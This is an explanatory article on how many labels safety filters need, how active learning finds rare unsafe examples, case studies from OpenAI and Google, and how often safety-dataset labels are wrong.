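| 10% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 |
| 49% | 2% | 2,500 |

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves that 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) labels are enough. For the million rules above and 10% noise, this is about 547,000, compared with 1,700 for clean labels. Most of the increase comes from the ε² rather than the noise. The ε² appears because the simple proof estimates each rule's error rate separately. A sharper bound by Laird grows only as 1/ε, because two rules that differ on 1% of items can be compared on those items alone, where nine labels in ten match the right rule.

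The factor also implies that, with purely random errors and plenty of unlabelled items, a labelling budget is better spent labelling new items once than labelling the same ones three times. If each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, the factor is 2.8. The majority vote of three annotators is wrong 10.4% of the time, which lowers the factor to 1.6, but each item then needs three labels, which brings the total to 4.8.

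Developers don't need to know the noise rate η in advance. They can estimate it from the best rule's disagreement rate, which approaches η as the number of labels grows. This works only if one of the candidate rules is perfect. Otherwise, a disagreement rate of 12% could come from wrong labels, from errors in the rules, or from both.

### Errors that depend on the item

Symmetric noise is the mildest case. Under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, the chance of a wrong label varies from item to item but stays below some cap under 50%. Every item is therefore more likely to get the correct label than a wrong one, so a perfect rule still has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels.

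The number of labels needn't rise either, as long as the cap replaces η in the formula. Diochnos considers an adversary who gets a chance to flip each label with probability η and can choose whether to take it. The same number of labels is enough, because each label the adversary leaves correct improves the perfect rule's agreement with the labels at least as much as any bad rule's. Bounded noise is a special case in which the adversary flips the labels of hard items more often than those of easy ones.

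An adversary who can choose which items to mislabel is much more dangerous. Suppose questions about venom make up 1% of the training data. Flipping just over half of their labels, or just over 0.5% of all labels, makes the wrong answer the majority answer for that topic. If the rules are flexible enough to treat venom separately, the rule that fits the data best will get every venom question wrong, and more labels of the same kind won't help. Diochnos analyzes a mathematical version in which corrupting slightly more than ε/2 of the labels forces an error of at least ε. Annotators who share a misunderstanding about venom could do the same damage unintentionally. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives a learner whose guaranteed error is close to the share of corrupted labels, rather than about twice that share, but collecting more labels doesn't reduce the guaranteed error to zero.

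Item-dependent errors also make learning computationally harder. Efficient algorithms can learn linear classifiers under symmetric noise at any rate below 50%. Under bounded noise, where each item's error rate can vary up to a cap, the best known efficient algorithms guarantee only an error close to that cap (Diakonikolas, 2020, *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*). If annotators mislabel 20% of the hardest items but only 0.1% of items overall, the best linear rule might disagree with just 0.1% of the labels, but these algorithms would still guarantee only an error of about 20%.

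Efficient algorithms probably cannot do substantially better in the worst case. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, show that none can if a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as researchers believe. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, prove a similar limit for algorithms that use only aggregate statistics of the data. Their limit holds even when almost all examples are free of noise.

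The most general case allows any pattern of wrong labels, as well as correct labels that no available rule can fully reproduce. The goal is then to get within ε of the best rule's error. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), the number of labels grows as d/ε² instead of d/ε, so at ε = 1% it can be 100 times as large. The increase is smaller when the best rule makes few errors, a case that Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas study separately in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* (2025).

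The computational results for this case are bleak. Servedio describes one by Daniely, which assumes that a certain kind of random logic puzzle is hard. Under that assumption, even if some linear rule fits 99% of the labels, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a rule noticeably better than a coin toss. Like the 4,000 unrelated items, these are worst cases. Ordinary training may still work on ordinary data, but a developer can't count on a guarantee.

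### Choosing what to label

All these counts assume that people label randomly chosen items. In active learning, the current classifier helps choose which items people label next, which in simple cases greatly reduces the number of labels needed.

Suppose a filter must learn a single number, the quantity of a chemical above which a request is unsafe. With random labels, it could set its threshold at the smallest quantity that anyone marked unsafe. This threshold misclassifies more than 0.1% of requests only if no labelled request falls in the 0.1% just above the true threshold. About 3,000 labels bring the probability of that below 5%. With active learning, the developer can sort the unlabelled requests by quantity and ask for a label on the middle one. The answer settles half of the requests, and the developer next asks about the middle of the other half. After ten labels, less than 0.1%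 of the requests remain in doubt. To reach an error rate of ε, random labelling takes about 1/ε labels and this kind of binary search takes about log(1/ε), as *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains.

The saving disappears if the unsafe requests instead fill a narrow band on the scale, with safe requests on both sides. If the band contains 0.1% of requests, finding it can take about 1,000 labels, however carefully the learner chooses them, because each "safe" answer rules out very little. Once a label lands inside the band, two binary searches locate its edges.

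The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures the difference between these cases. It is based on the rules that differ from the best rule on at most a share r of items. θ is the share of items on which at least one of these rules disagrees with the best rule, divided by r, for whichever r makes the ratio largest. With a single threshold, nearly right rules disagree with the best rule only close to the true threshold, and θ is 2. With the narrow band, a rule can put a tiny band anywhere on the scale and still be nearly right, so the disagreements cover the whole scale and θ is about 1,000.

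With clean labels and a perfect rule, an active learner needs roughly θ · d · log(1/ε) labels, according to *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011). This is far fewer than d/ε when θ = 2, but no fewer when θ = 1,000 and the error is 0.1%. Rare unsafe content scattered over many topics looks more like the band than the threshold.

If 10% of labels are wrong, a ten-step binary search has a 35% chance of going the right way at every step. Getting each label several times fixes this if the errors are independent, but it may not help if people keep misreading the same request.

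When no rule fits perfectly, the number of labels that even an ideal active learner needs grows at least as fast as (ν/ε)², where ν is the best rule's error rate and ε is the excess error allowed. Suppose annotators are split 55 to 45 over a group of similar requests that makes up 10% of traffic. Siding with the majority gives an error of 4.5% of traffic, and siding with the minority gives 5.5%. To avoid the extra point of error, the learner has to identify the majority, which takes about 270 labels for 95% confidence. If the split is 50.5 to 49.5, the wrong choice adds only 0.1 points of error, but identifying the majority takes about 27,000 labels. Active learning can direct every label to the contested requests, but it can't make each label more informative.

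Active learning still has an advantage here. Hanneke proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that the main term in the number of labels is always smaller than for random labelling, by a factor proportional to ν, the best rule's error rate. If the best rule is wrong on 5% of items, active learning needs roughly a twentieth as many labels, up to a constant factor. The disagreement coefficient no longer appears in this term. But for both methods, a tenfold smaller ε requires about 100 times as many labels.

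The exponential saving can remain while the target error is well above the noise. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) recounts proofs of this for thresholds and some linear classifiers. Letting the classifier decline to answer when the labels are close to an even split can also recover the saving, as in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022). A safety filter could pass those items to a person or a larger model. Gains in practice have been modest so far. In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) measured improvements of 1–4% over random sampling.

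### Why unsafe examples are the scarce resource

A bound on overall error guarantees very little about a safety filter. If 0.1% of items are unsafe, a filter that blocks nothing has an error rate of 0.1%, which meets the 1% target that took 1,700 labels.

The derivation for a finite list of rules also applies to unsafe items alone. A rule that misses more than 5% of them agrees with n random unsafe labels with probability below 0.95^n. With a million rules and 95% confidence, the developer needs about 340 unsafe examples (16.8 / 0.05). By the same argument, keeping the false-block rate below 0.1% requires about 16,800 safe examples (16.8 / 0.001).

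Safe examples are much easier to collect than unsafe ones, even though more of them are required. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 17,000 items contains all the safe examples required but only about 17 unsafe ones. Collecting 340 unsafe examples takes about 340,000 random items. Developers can shorten the search by looking where unsafe items are common, but the guarantee then covers only unsafe items like the ones they find.

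Statisticians have reached the same conclusion for logistic regression, the standard method for fitting a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) models rare events by letting the share of positives shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. In this setting, the error in the estimated weights falls with the square root of the number of positives, not of the whole dataset. A million items with 1,000 positives therefore carry information on the scale of 1,000 examples. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) proves the same result for a broader family of models.

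A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a filter has to estimate how much a feature's average differs between unsafe and safe items. If the feature varies equally within both groups, the estimate's variance is proportional to 1/N₁ + 1/N₀, where N₁ is the number of unsafe examples and N₀ the number of safe ones. With 100 of each, the sum is 0.020. Raising the number of safe examples to 1,000 lowers it to 0.011, but raising it to 100,000 lowers the sum only to 0.010. Adding another 100 unsafe examples would then halve the sum.

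Very few positives can also make the fit unstable. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) reports simulations with 500 or 1,000 items, 20 or 50 features, and positives making up 1% or 0.5% of the data, which averages 2.5 to 10 positives per dataset. With so few positives, some combination of features often separates them almost perfectly from the negatives by chance. Ordinary logistic regression then produces huge weights and does badly on new data, and the instability gets worse with more features. A penalty on large weights (ridge regularisation) prevents many of these failures. A probe with thousands of features and ten unsafe examples needs a penalty like this even more.

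## Which examples are worth labelling?

When 0.1% of outputs are unsafe, collecting 340 unsafe examples at random takes about 340,000 labels. Active learning can avoid most of this work. Developers run the current filter over a large pool of unlabelled outputs, pick a few thousand for people to label, retrain the filter on the new labels and repeat. Scoring the pool takes little compute, so the main decision is which outputs to pick.

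### Five ways to pick

One option is to label items that the filter scores as probably unsafe. If the filter is any good, labellers will find many more unsafe items this way than in a random sample. They will also find false blocks, because the filter would have blocked every safe item in the batch. But they will miss unsafe items with low scores, because nobody looks at those.

This rule can do worse than random choice when used alone. In *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on film-review sentences in which one of the two classes was much rarer than the other. With 10% of the pool labelled, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 79% for a method that favours the highest scores, 88% for random choice and 89% for uncertainty sampling.

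Uncertainty sampling picks the items that the filter scores closest to 0.5. It is a practical version of the binary search for a threshold, because each label helps locate the boundary between safe and unsafe. It can reduce both misses and false blocks near the boundary, but it does not select for labelling an unsafe item that the filter confidently scores at 0.02.

Uncertainty sampling can also fill a batch with near-copies of one awkward request. Developers can prevent this by grouping similar items with a pretrained model and taking the most uncertain items from each cluster. This mainly reduces misses on rare kinds of unsafe content. Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, tested this method on about 11,000 Reddit posts, where emergencies such as fires were the rarest category. They chose 100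 posts with each method and had a language model write five variations of each post. The resulting datasets contained 30 emergencies with clustering, 24 with uncertainty alone and 12 with random choice. These came from only about five, four and two original posts, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

Developers can target misses more directly by starting from an unsafe item that the filter wrongly passes. They search the pool for the most similar items and label those, whatever scores the filter gives them. This can uncover confident mistakes, but only of kinds that someone has already noticed.

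All these rules select training examples that don't represent the filter's traffic. Suppose 40% of the labelled items are unsafe, but only 3.4% of the traffic is. Even if the selection changed only this proportion, a score of 0.5 would correspond to odds of (3.4/96.6) / (40/60), or a 5% chance that an item in real traffic is unsafe. In practice, selection also changes which kinds of items are labelled, so no simple formula corrects the scores completely. Developers can also label a random sample of the traffic and use it to check the scores and set the threshold.

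The random share can give some items a higher chance of selection than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that favours risky and widely seen posts but still gives unbiased estimates. Such schemes weight each label in inverse proportion to the item's chance of selection, so a post with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000 posts.

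### OpenAI's moderation filter

For the moderation filter that OpenAI described in 2022, Markov and colleagues combined three of these rules. They drew a large random sample of production data, masked personal information and scored every item with the latest filter. They then picked some items at random, some from those above a score threshold in each category, and some with scores closest to 0.5. They weighted these items by the square root of the size of the group they came from, so that a group 100 times as large as another got only ten times the weight.

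The test of the method started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. Each of three rounds added about 2,000 examples to the training set, selected from 500,000 scored production samples. A comparison run used the same procedure with random selection. The table shows how much of each kind of unsafe content the two methods found.

| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
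| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |

About 40% of the actively selected items were unsafe in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. At the rates found for hateful threats, 6,000 new labels would include about 40 examples with active selection and about two with random selection.

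Active learning improved the filter more than random sampling did in every category, and up to ten times as much in rare ones. The experiment tested the three rules together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Markov and colleagues left out diversity sampling because it required too much computation.

### DALL·E 2's image filters

OpenAI needed a different search for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, because it wanted to remove nearly all violent and sexual images from the training data. It trained a first classifier on a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, then lowered the threshold until the classifier caught nearly all known unsafe images, along with many harmless ones. People then labelled the flagged images.

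Most of the flagged images were harmless. Labelling them trained the classifier to stop flagging similar ones and spared the labellers from looking at many disturbing pictures. But it couldn't reveal unsafe images that the classifier had failed to flag. A classifier that catches nearly 100% of known unsafe images can still miss a kind of violence that the labelled set doesn't contain.

OpenAI therefore added a search for misses, which worked in three steps:

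1. It trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, leaving out a different part of the labelled data each time, and tested each version on the part it hadn't seen. This identified unsafe images that the classifier tended to misjudge as safe.
2. It searched the hundreds of millions of unlabelled images for those that looked most similar.
3. People labelled the images it found, and OpenAI added them to the training data.

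The search took minutes with enough processors. OpenAI doesn't report the miss rate before or after the search, so it is hard to judge how much it helped. The final filters removed about 5% of the training images. Most of these were harmless, and a disproportionate share had captions mentioning women. OpenAI accepted the false alarms because it could do more training later but could not easily remove what the model had already learned.

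### Google's ad filter

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), from Google's advertising business, makes the most striking recent claim for selecting examples carefully. It describes a method for finding ads that break a policy, such as clickbait.

A language model is given a written description of clickbait and labels a large number of ads. Software then clusters the ads labelled "clickbait" and those labelled "benign" separately. Where two clusters overlap, it finds pairs of ads that are close together but have opposite labels. For example, the model might label "Doctors hate this trick" as clickbait and "Doctors recommend this trick" as benign. At least one label in such a pair may well be wrong, so experts judge both ads. If there are too many pairs, those that cover more of the data take priority.

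Krause and Chang used Cohen's kappa because plain accuracy is of little use when experts disagree. They split the experts' labels randomly into a training set and a test set, retrained the model and repeated the process until its agreement with the experts stopped improving. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The table gives each model's kappa with the experts.

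| Model | Task | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved substantially but remained well below the experts' agreement with one another (0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one). The smaller model hardly improved. It matched its earlier results with far fewer labels, but those results were poor, and barely better than chance on the harder task.

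The reduction in the experiments was also much smaller than 10,000-fold. The expert training sets contained roughly 400 and 250 ads, about 1/250 and 1/400 the size of the crowd's. The 10,000-fold figure refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no kappas. The test sets contained another 250 and 150 ads, and two experts rated each ad, so the two tasks required about 1,300 and 800 expert judgements.

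### What caused Google's improvement?

The comparison can't show that choosing better examples caused the improvement, because the labels were better too. On the ads the experts judged, the crowd's kappa with the experts was 0.59 for the easier task and 0.41 for the harder one. The balance of the data also changed, with about 40% of the selected ads breaking the policy compared with about 5% of those the crowd labelled. To separate these effects, Google would have needed experts to label a few hundred random ads, or the crowd to label the selected pairs.

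Better labels can help without any special selection. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compared four models trained on 1,497 tweets labelled by people with the same models trained on 1,497 other tweets labelled by a language model. Human labels raised F1 by 2.9 to 3.3 points. Using all 11,451 machine-labelled tweets narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Krause and Chang report that their method reliably beats crowd labels only when kappa between the experts is above 0.8, which suggests that selection alone isn't enough.

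The test sets favoured the new method as well. Their ads came from the same search for confusing pairs as the expert-labelled training ads, while the other models had been trained mostly on ordinary ads. The kappas therefore don't show how often either model would block a typical, harmless ad. The test sets were also small. A kappa in this range has a standard error of roughly 0.08 on 150 ads, so the rise from 0.23 to 0.38 could be partly luck. The rise from 0.36 to 0.56, on 250 ads, is more convincing.

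### Finding the first examples

Active learning has a cold-start problem, because it needs a filter that already recognises some unsafe items, and training that filter takes unsafe examples. Markov and colleagues dealt with this by having GPT-3 write texts about self-harm. To vary the results, they filled a template with random details, such as the narrator's age, the type of text and an unrelated word like "camera". Google's method avoids the problem by using a prompted language model as the first filter, though Krause and Chang note that this model initially misses many violations.

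Many developers start with a keyword search, which can work well if the harmful content is explicit. *Is More Data Better?* (Kirk, Vidgen and Hale, 2022) simulated active learning on pools of 20,000 Wikipedia comments or tweets, starting with 20 examples from a keyword search. With uncertainty sampling, a small pretrained language model needed 170 to 300 labels to reach 90% of the F1 it achieved with all 20,000.

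Most of that saving came from pretraining rather than selection. On Wikipedia comments with 5% or 10% abuse, random choice needed only 100 to 150 more labels than selection. But selection also produced a better model when abuse was rare. With 5% abuse, the model reached an F1 of 0.855 with at most 2,000 selected labels, compared with 0.807 with all 20,000, probably because the selected set had a more even balance of abusive and harmless comments. Kirk and colleagues caution that the abuse in both datasets is mostly explicit, which makes it easier to learn from a few examples.

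### Unsafe content that never comes up

A keyword search can also bias which examples are selected later. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, give the example of searching for news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous, but "birth control" mostly finds articles with a Catholic perspective. A filter trained on those articles may give low scores to other articles about contraception, and then uncertainty sampling won't select them.

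They tested this on social media comments, of which 1.34% were hate speech against a religious group. The first 100 labels included 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims. Each method then chose 1,000 more comments to label, over ten rounds. The table shows how well the resulting filters did on new comments, averaged over 25 runs.

| Selection method | Hate against Muslims caught | Hate against other religions caught | F1 |
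|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49% | 17% | 0.13 |
| Uncertainty | 10% | 2% | 0.06 |
| Core-set | 30% | 16% | 0.10 |
| Discriminative | 53% | 55% | 0.16 |
| Discriminative, balanced | 34% | 37% | 0.18 |

Core-set selection repeatedly picks the comment farthest from anything already labelled. Discriminative selection trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks the comments it most confidently classifies as unlabelled. The balanced version takes half of each batch from comments that the filter predicts are hateful. Core-set and discriminative selection both pick unfamiliar comments, and Silcock and Löwe couldn't explain why core-set selection did so much worse.

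Uncertainty sampling did worst, even though it found 69 additional hateful comments to learn from and random sampling found about ten. Finding many unsafe examples, as OpenAI's method did, therefore doesn't guarantee a better filter. The biased start was only part of the problem, because uncertainty sampling still produced a filter that caught only 5% of the hate speech when the first hateful comments covered all the religions.

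F1 understates much of the difference between the methods. Random sampling's F1 score was not significantly lower than the best one in the table, but its filter caught less than half as much hate against the missing religions. None of the filters would be usable, because more than four in five of the comments they flagged were not religious hate speech.

A biased start doesn't always matter. In a second test, the classifier had to find world and sports news among business and technology stories, and the first labelled examples included no sports articles. With every active method, it still caught 86% to 91% of sports articles, compared with 56% for random sampling.

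The difference may come from how much a filter can learn about one kind of content from another. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured this for probes that detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. A probe typically needed 7 to 11 synthetic examples of one kind of conversation to get half of the possible improvement on that kind. The three concepts differed much more in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others. On real conversations, the typical AUROC for other kinds was 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for following instructions.

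Developers can use a small labelled set that covers several topics to test whether a filter trained on one topic ranks examples from the others well. If it does, a topic missing from the first labels matters less. If it doesn't, they need examples of every topic, and more examples from the topics they already have won't make up for the missing ones.

### Hard examples that teach the filter nothing

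Uncertainty sampling works only if a label can resolve the filter's uncertainty. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti et al., 2021) tested eight active learning methods on models that answer questions about images, and none reliably beat random selection. The methods kept choosing questions that the models couldn't learn to answer, such as what a symbol on a blanket means. Removing these questions from the pool made active learning more efficient. A safety filter that sees one message at a time would have the same trouble with a threat that makes sense only alongside an earlier message.

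Uncertainty sampling can work better when the model has good pretrained features. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (2022), Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues trained models to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photos where 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Uncertainty sampling with a pretrained model picked many of the exceptions, and the model learned from them to rely on the bird instead of the background. Random sampling needed five times as many labels, and 1.3 to 1.8 times as many on three other datasets. Without pretraining, uncertainty sampling either gave no benefit or made the results worse. For a safety filter, the equivalent of a waterbird on land might be a harmless question that contains the word "kill".

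Items the filter is uncertain about are often hard for people to label too. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) therefore proposes giving the most uncertain items to the most accurate labellers. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a video platform's system that accepts a model's label when the score is very high or very low and sends everything in between to people. Staff also check a sample of the automatically accepted labels, where they can catch the model's confident mistakes.

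The damage these errors do seems to vary by dataset. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, trained simple classifiers on up to 120 labels from three datasets, with wrong labels either spread at random or concentrated on difficult items. On breast cancer data, concentrated errors reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling by about one percentage point more than random errors did, at most of the noise rates tested. On the other two datasets, concentrating the errors made no clear difference. Even with 30% wrong labels, uncertainty sampling did at least as well as random sampling on average over the whole run.

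Another result from Uy's experiments matters more for safety filters. With all labels correct, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points on data from a gamma-ray telescope, but it lowered recall by 3.2 points at a false-positive rate of 1% and by 9.2 points at 10%. Labels near a score of 0.5 probably help the classifier place the boundary there but help less with ranking items that have more extreme scores. A filter with a very low false-block rate depends on that ranking.

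Wrong labels can also affect methods that seek diversity. Some of these methods pick one typical example to represent each region of the data, and *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) warns that label noise can be especially harmful to them. If the only label in a region is wrong, the filter may misjudge everything nearby.

### When a new model inherits the labels

Labels often outlast the filter that helped to choose them. To test whether such labels remain useful, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, had three kinds of text classifier select training data for themselves and for one another. With 20% of the pool labelled, classifiers trained on data they had selected themselves beat those trained on randomly selected data in 10 of 12 cases, but classifiers trained on data selected by a different kind did so in only 10 of 24.

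The problem seems smaller for modern language models, which resemble one another more than those classifiers did. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that data selected by one pretrained language model usually works reasonably well for training another. In the Reddit experiment, Hassan and colleagues used BERT to choose the posts and then trained other models on them. The best of these, RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 71.5 with the clustered selection and 66.0 with the random one. Both training sets also included the variations written by a language model.

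## How often are safety labels wrong, and can the mistakes be found?

Choosing the right examples doesn't help much if people label them wrongly. It is hard to say how often this happens, because some published figures count how often two labellers disagree, some how often a careful checker finds a label wrong, and some how many labels software flags as suspicious.

### Three figures for one dataset

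BeaverTails is a collection of questions and chatbot answers that crowdworkers marked safe or unsafe. The larger version has about 334,000 labels for 100,000 question–answer pairs (*BeaverTails*, 2023). Zhu, Wang and colleagues checked the labels in BeaverTails and other datasets used to make language models harmless, both by hand and with software (*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, 2023).

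| What the comparison is between | Labels that differ | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two crowdworkers | 18.3% | Disagreement |
| The dataset and a careful annotator (200 items) | 10.7% | Error |
| The dataset and software that compares similar texts | 7.0% | Suspected error |

The 18.3% disagreement rate is consistent with the 10.7% error rate from the hand check. If each worker is wrong on a share e of items, independently of the other, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Disagreement of 18.3% then implies that e is about 10.2%. But two workers who make the same mistake agree with each other, so low disagreement doesn't prove that labels are right. In the smaller version of BeaverTails, only one worker labelled each item, so disagreement can't be measured.

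The hand check isn't a perfect standard either, because the annotator had read explanations from two versions of ChatGPT and may sometimes have accepted their conclusions.

As with Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes, an apparent error can be a difference of policy. In one exchange from the dataset JailJudge, labelled "safe", a chatbot explains how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. *CourtGuard* (2026) counts the label as a mistake because the safety standard of the industry consortium MLCommons forbids presenting false and potentially harmful information as fact. But if the original labellers had no rule about misinformation, the label was correct under their policy.

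### Harm is harder to label than refusal

Three people labelled each of the 1,725 prompts and answers in the test set for the guard model WildGuard. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labellers. It was 0.72 for whether the model had refused, 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether the answer was harmful. Deciding whether a text is harmful takes more judgement than deciding whether a model refused.

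These kappas measure agreement between individual labellers. The finished labels are probably better, because Rao and colleagues took the majority vote and dropped items on which no two people agreed. They then ran GPT-4 on the rest and inspected the items where its answer differed from the majority's.

Agreement also varies with the kind of harm. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021), kappa was 0.50 for replies that offend the user but 0.24 for replies that overlook a risk to the user. The workers had good approval records, had to pass test questions and earned about $25 an hour, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low figure.

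Across 11 datasets built from five collections, the software that Zhu and colleagues used flagged an average of 6.2% of labels as wrong. The lowest figure was 2.2%, for obscene online comments, and the highest was 15.1%, for a dataset from Anthropic called Harmless. Anthropic's annotators had only said which of two conversations was more harmless. Zhu and colleagues split the pairs and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, even though both might be harmful. This accounts for much of the 15.1%, since the software flagged 5.4% when they kept the pairs together.

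A cut-off can have a similar effect. In Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments, several people rated each comment. Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of its raters did, so a comment can be labelled toxic even if most of its raters disagreed.

### Labels depend on who gives them

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied two datasets of people's ratings of AI conversations and prompts. Removing the annotators whose ratings were least consistent flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction, rather than just scattering around the same average as the others. A filter trained on everyone's labels would therefore learn a different rule from one trained only on the consistent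 annotators' labels for the same prompts.

Consistent annotators can still disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research that has repeatedly found that the same question works differently across demographic and cultural groups. If one group takes "harmful" to mean "offensive" and another takes it to mean "dangerous", each annotator may still answer consistently, so asking them again won't reveal the difference. Averaging the two groups' answers produces a label that matches neither meaning.

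Labels also depend on the labeler's expertise. Google's crowdworkers agreed with its experts much less than the experts agreed with one another. For *MetaHarm* (2025), experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo all judged the same YouTube videos. At least two of the three judged 20.5% of the videos to be harmless, but only 3.0% were harmless according to all three. Developers who each relied on a different one of these groups would get very different datasets, and they wouldn't notice the problem by measuring agreement within their own group.

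### When a language model does the labelling

Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check much of WildGuard's training data and audited 500 of its labels. GPT-4 matched the majority of human annotators on 95% of items for refusal, 92% for harmful prompts and 82% for harmful answers. Some of the disagreements are probably human error, since people also agreed with each other least about harmful answers. For 1,888 prompts from real users, the harm labels came from OpenAI's moderation filter. If that filter misses some kind of harm, these labels train WildGuard to treat that harm as safe.

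Voting reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a labeller is wrong 9% of the time, at random. The majority of five such labellers is wrong only 0.6% of the time. Now suppose a model is always right on 90% of items but gets the other 10% wrong nine times out of ten. Its error rate is also 9%, but taking the majority of five answers per item raises it to 9.9%, because the occasional correct answers on the difficult items are usually outvoted.

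*CourtGuard* compared two setups, a single model that reasons before judging and several copies that vote. It tested both on attacks on chatbots, with labels that people had verified using the MLCommons standard.

| Model | One judge | Several voting | With the written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 76.9% | 76.7% | 89.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.8% | 78.1% | 91.8% |

Voting made no useful difference to accuracy. In the last column, the models looked up the relevant rules and also argued both sides before giving a verdict, so the gain isn't due to the policy alone. Still, every voter applied the wrong rule, and that probably caused many of the original errors.

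A jury of different models can do better if the models make different mistakes, but models often learn from similar text, so they may make the same ones. People provide a more independent check, and Aegis 2.0 used both people and such a jury to label its data.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues also expect errors in model-made labels to depend on the item (*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, 2026). Their experiments were on a different task, detecting claims that a source document doesn't support. Item-dependent errors in the training labels hurt those detectors significantly, but random errors did not.

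Models are also used to correct existing labels. For a guard model of the same name, *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) combined private company data with public datasets, including ToxicChat (real users' messages to a chatbot) and WildGuard's test set. It mapped the labels onto four categories: toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "teacher" model, then explained and labelled each item.

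| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 48,218 | 17,004 |
| Safe in the dataset, unsafe according to the teacher | 341 | 1,353 |
| Unsafe in the dataset, safe according to the teacher | 9,738 | 2,104 |
| Share of labels in dispute | 20.9% | 20.3% |

The 21% is how often the teacher model disagreed with the old labels, not a measured error rate. Some of the old labels were clearly poor, since manual audits showed that many relied on keywords and ignored context. Others may have been right until the researchers mapped them onto new categories. The three authors, who work for the vendor FutureAGI, checked samples of the changes but don't report how often the teacher was wrong.

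For 97% of the disputed text labels, the original label was unsafe and the teacher's was safe. If the teacher is too lenient about some kind of content, Protect will be too. The audio training data is the same texts read aloud by a speech generator, with the same labels, so it repeats every mistake in the text labels.

### When most of the unsafe labels are wrong

Suppose annotators label 10,000 random items, of which 1% are unsafe. They miss 10% of the unsafe items and mark 2% of the safe ones as unsafe.

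| | Really unsafe | Really safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked unsafe | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Marked safe | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The labels are 98% accurate, but 198 of the 288 "unsafe" labels (69%) are wrong. A filter trained on them would learn what "unsafe" means mostly from harmless items. Only about one in 970 "safe" labels is wrong.

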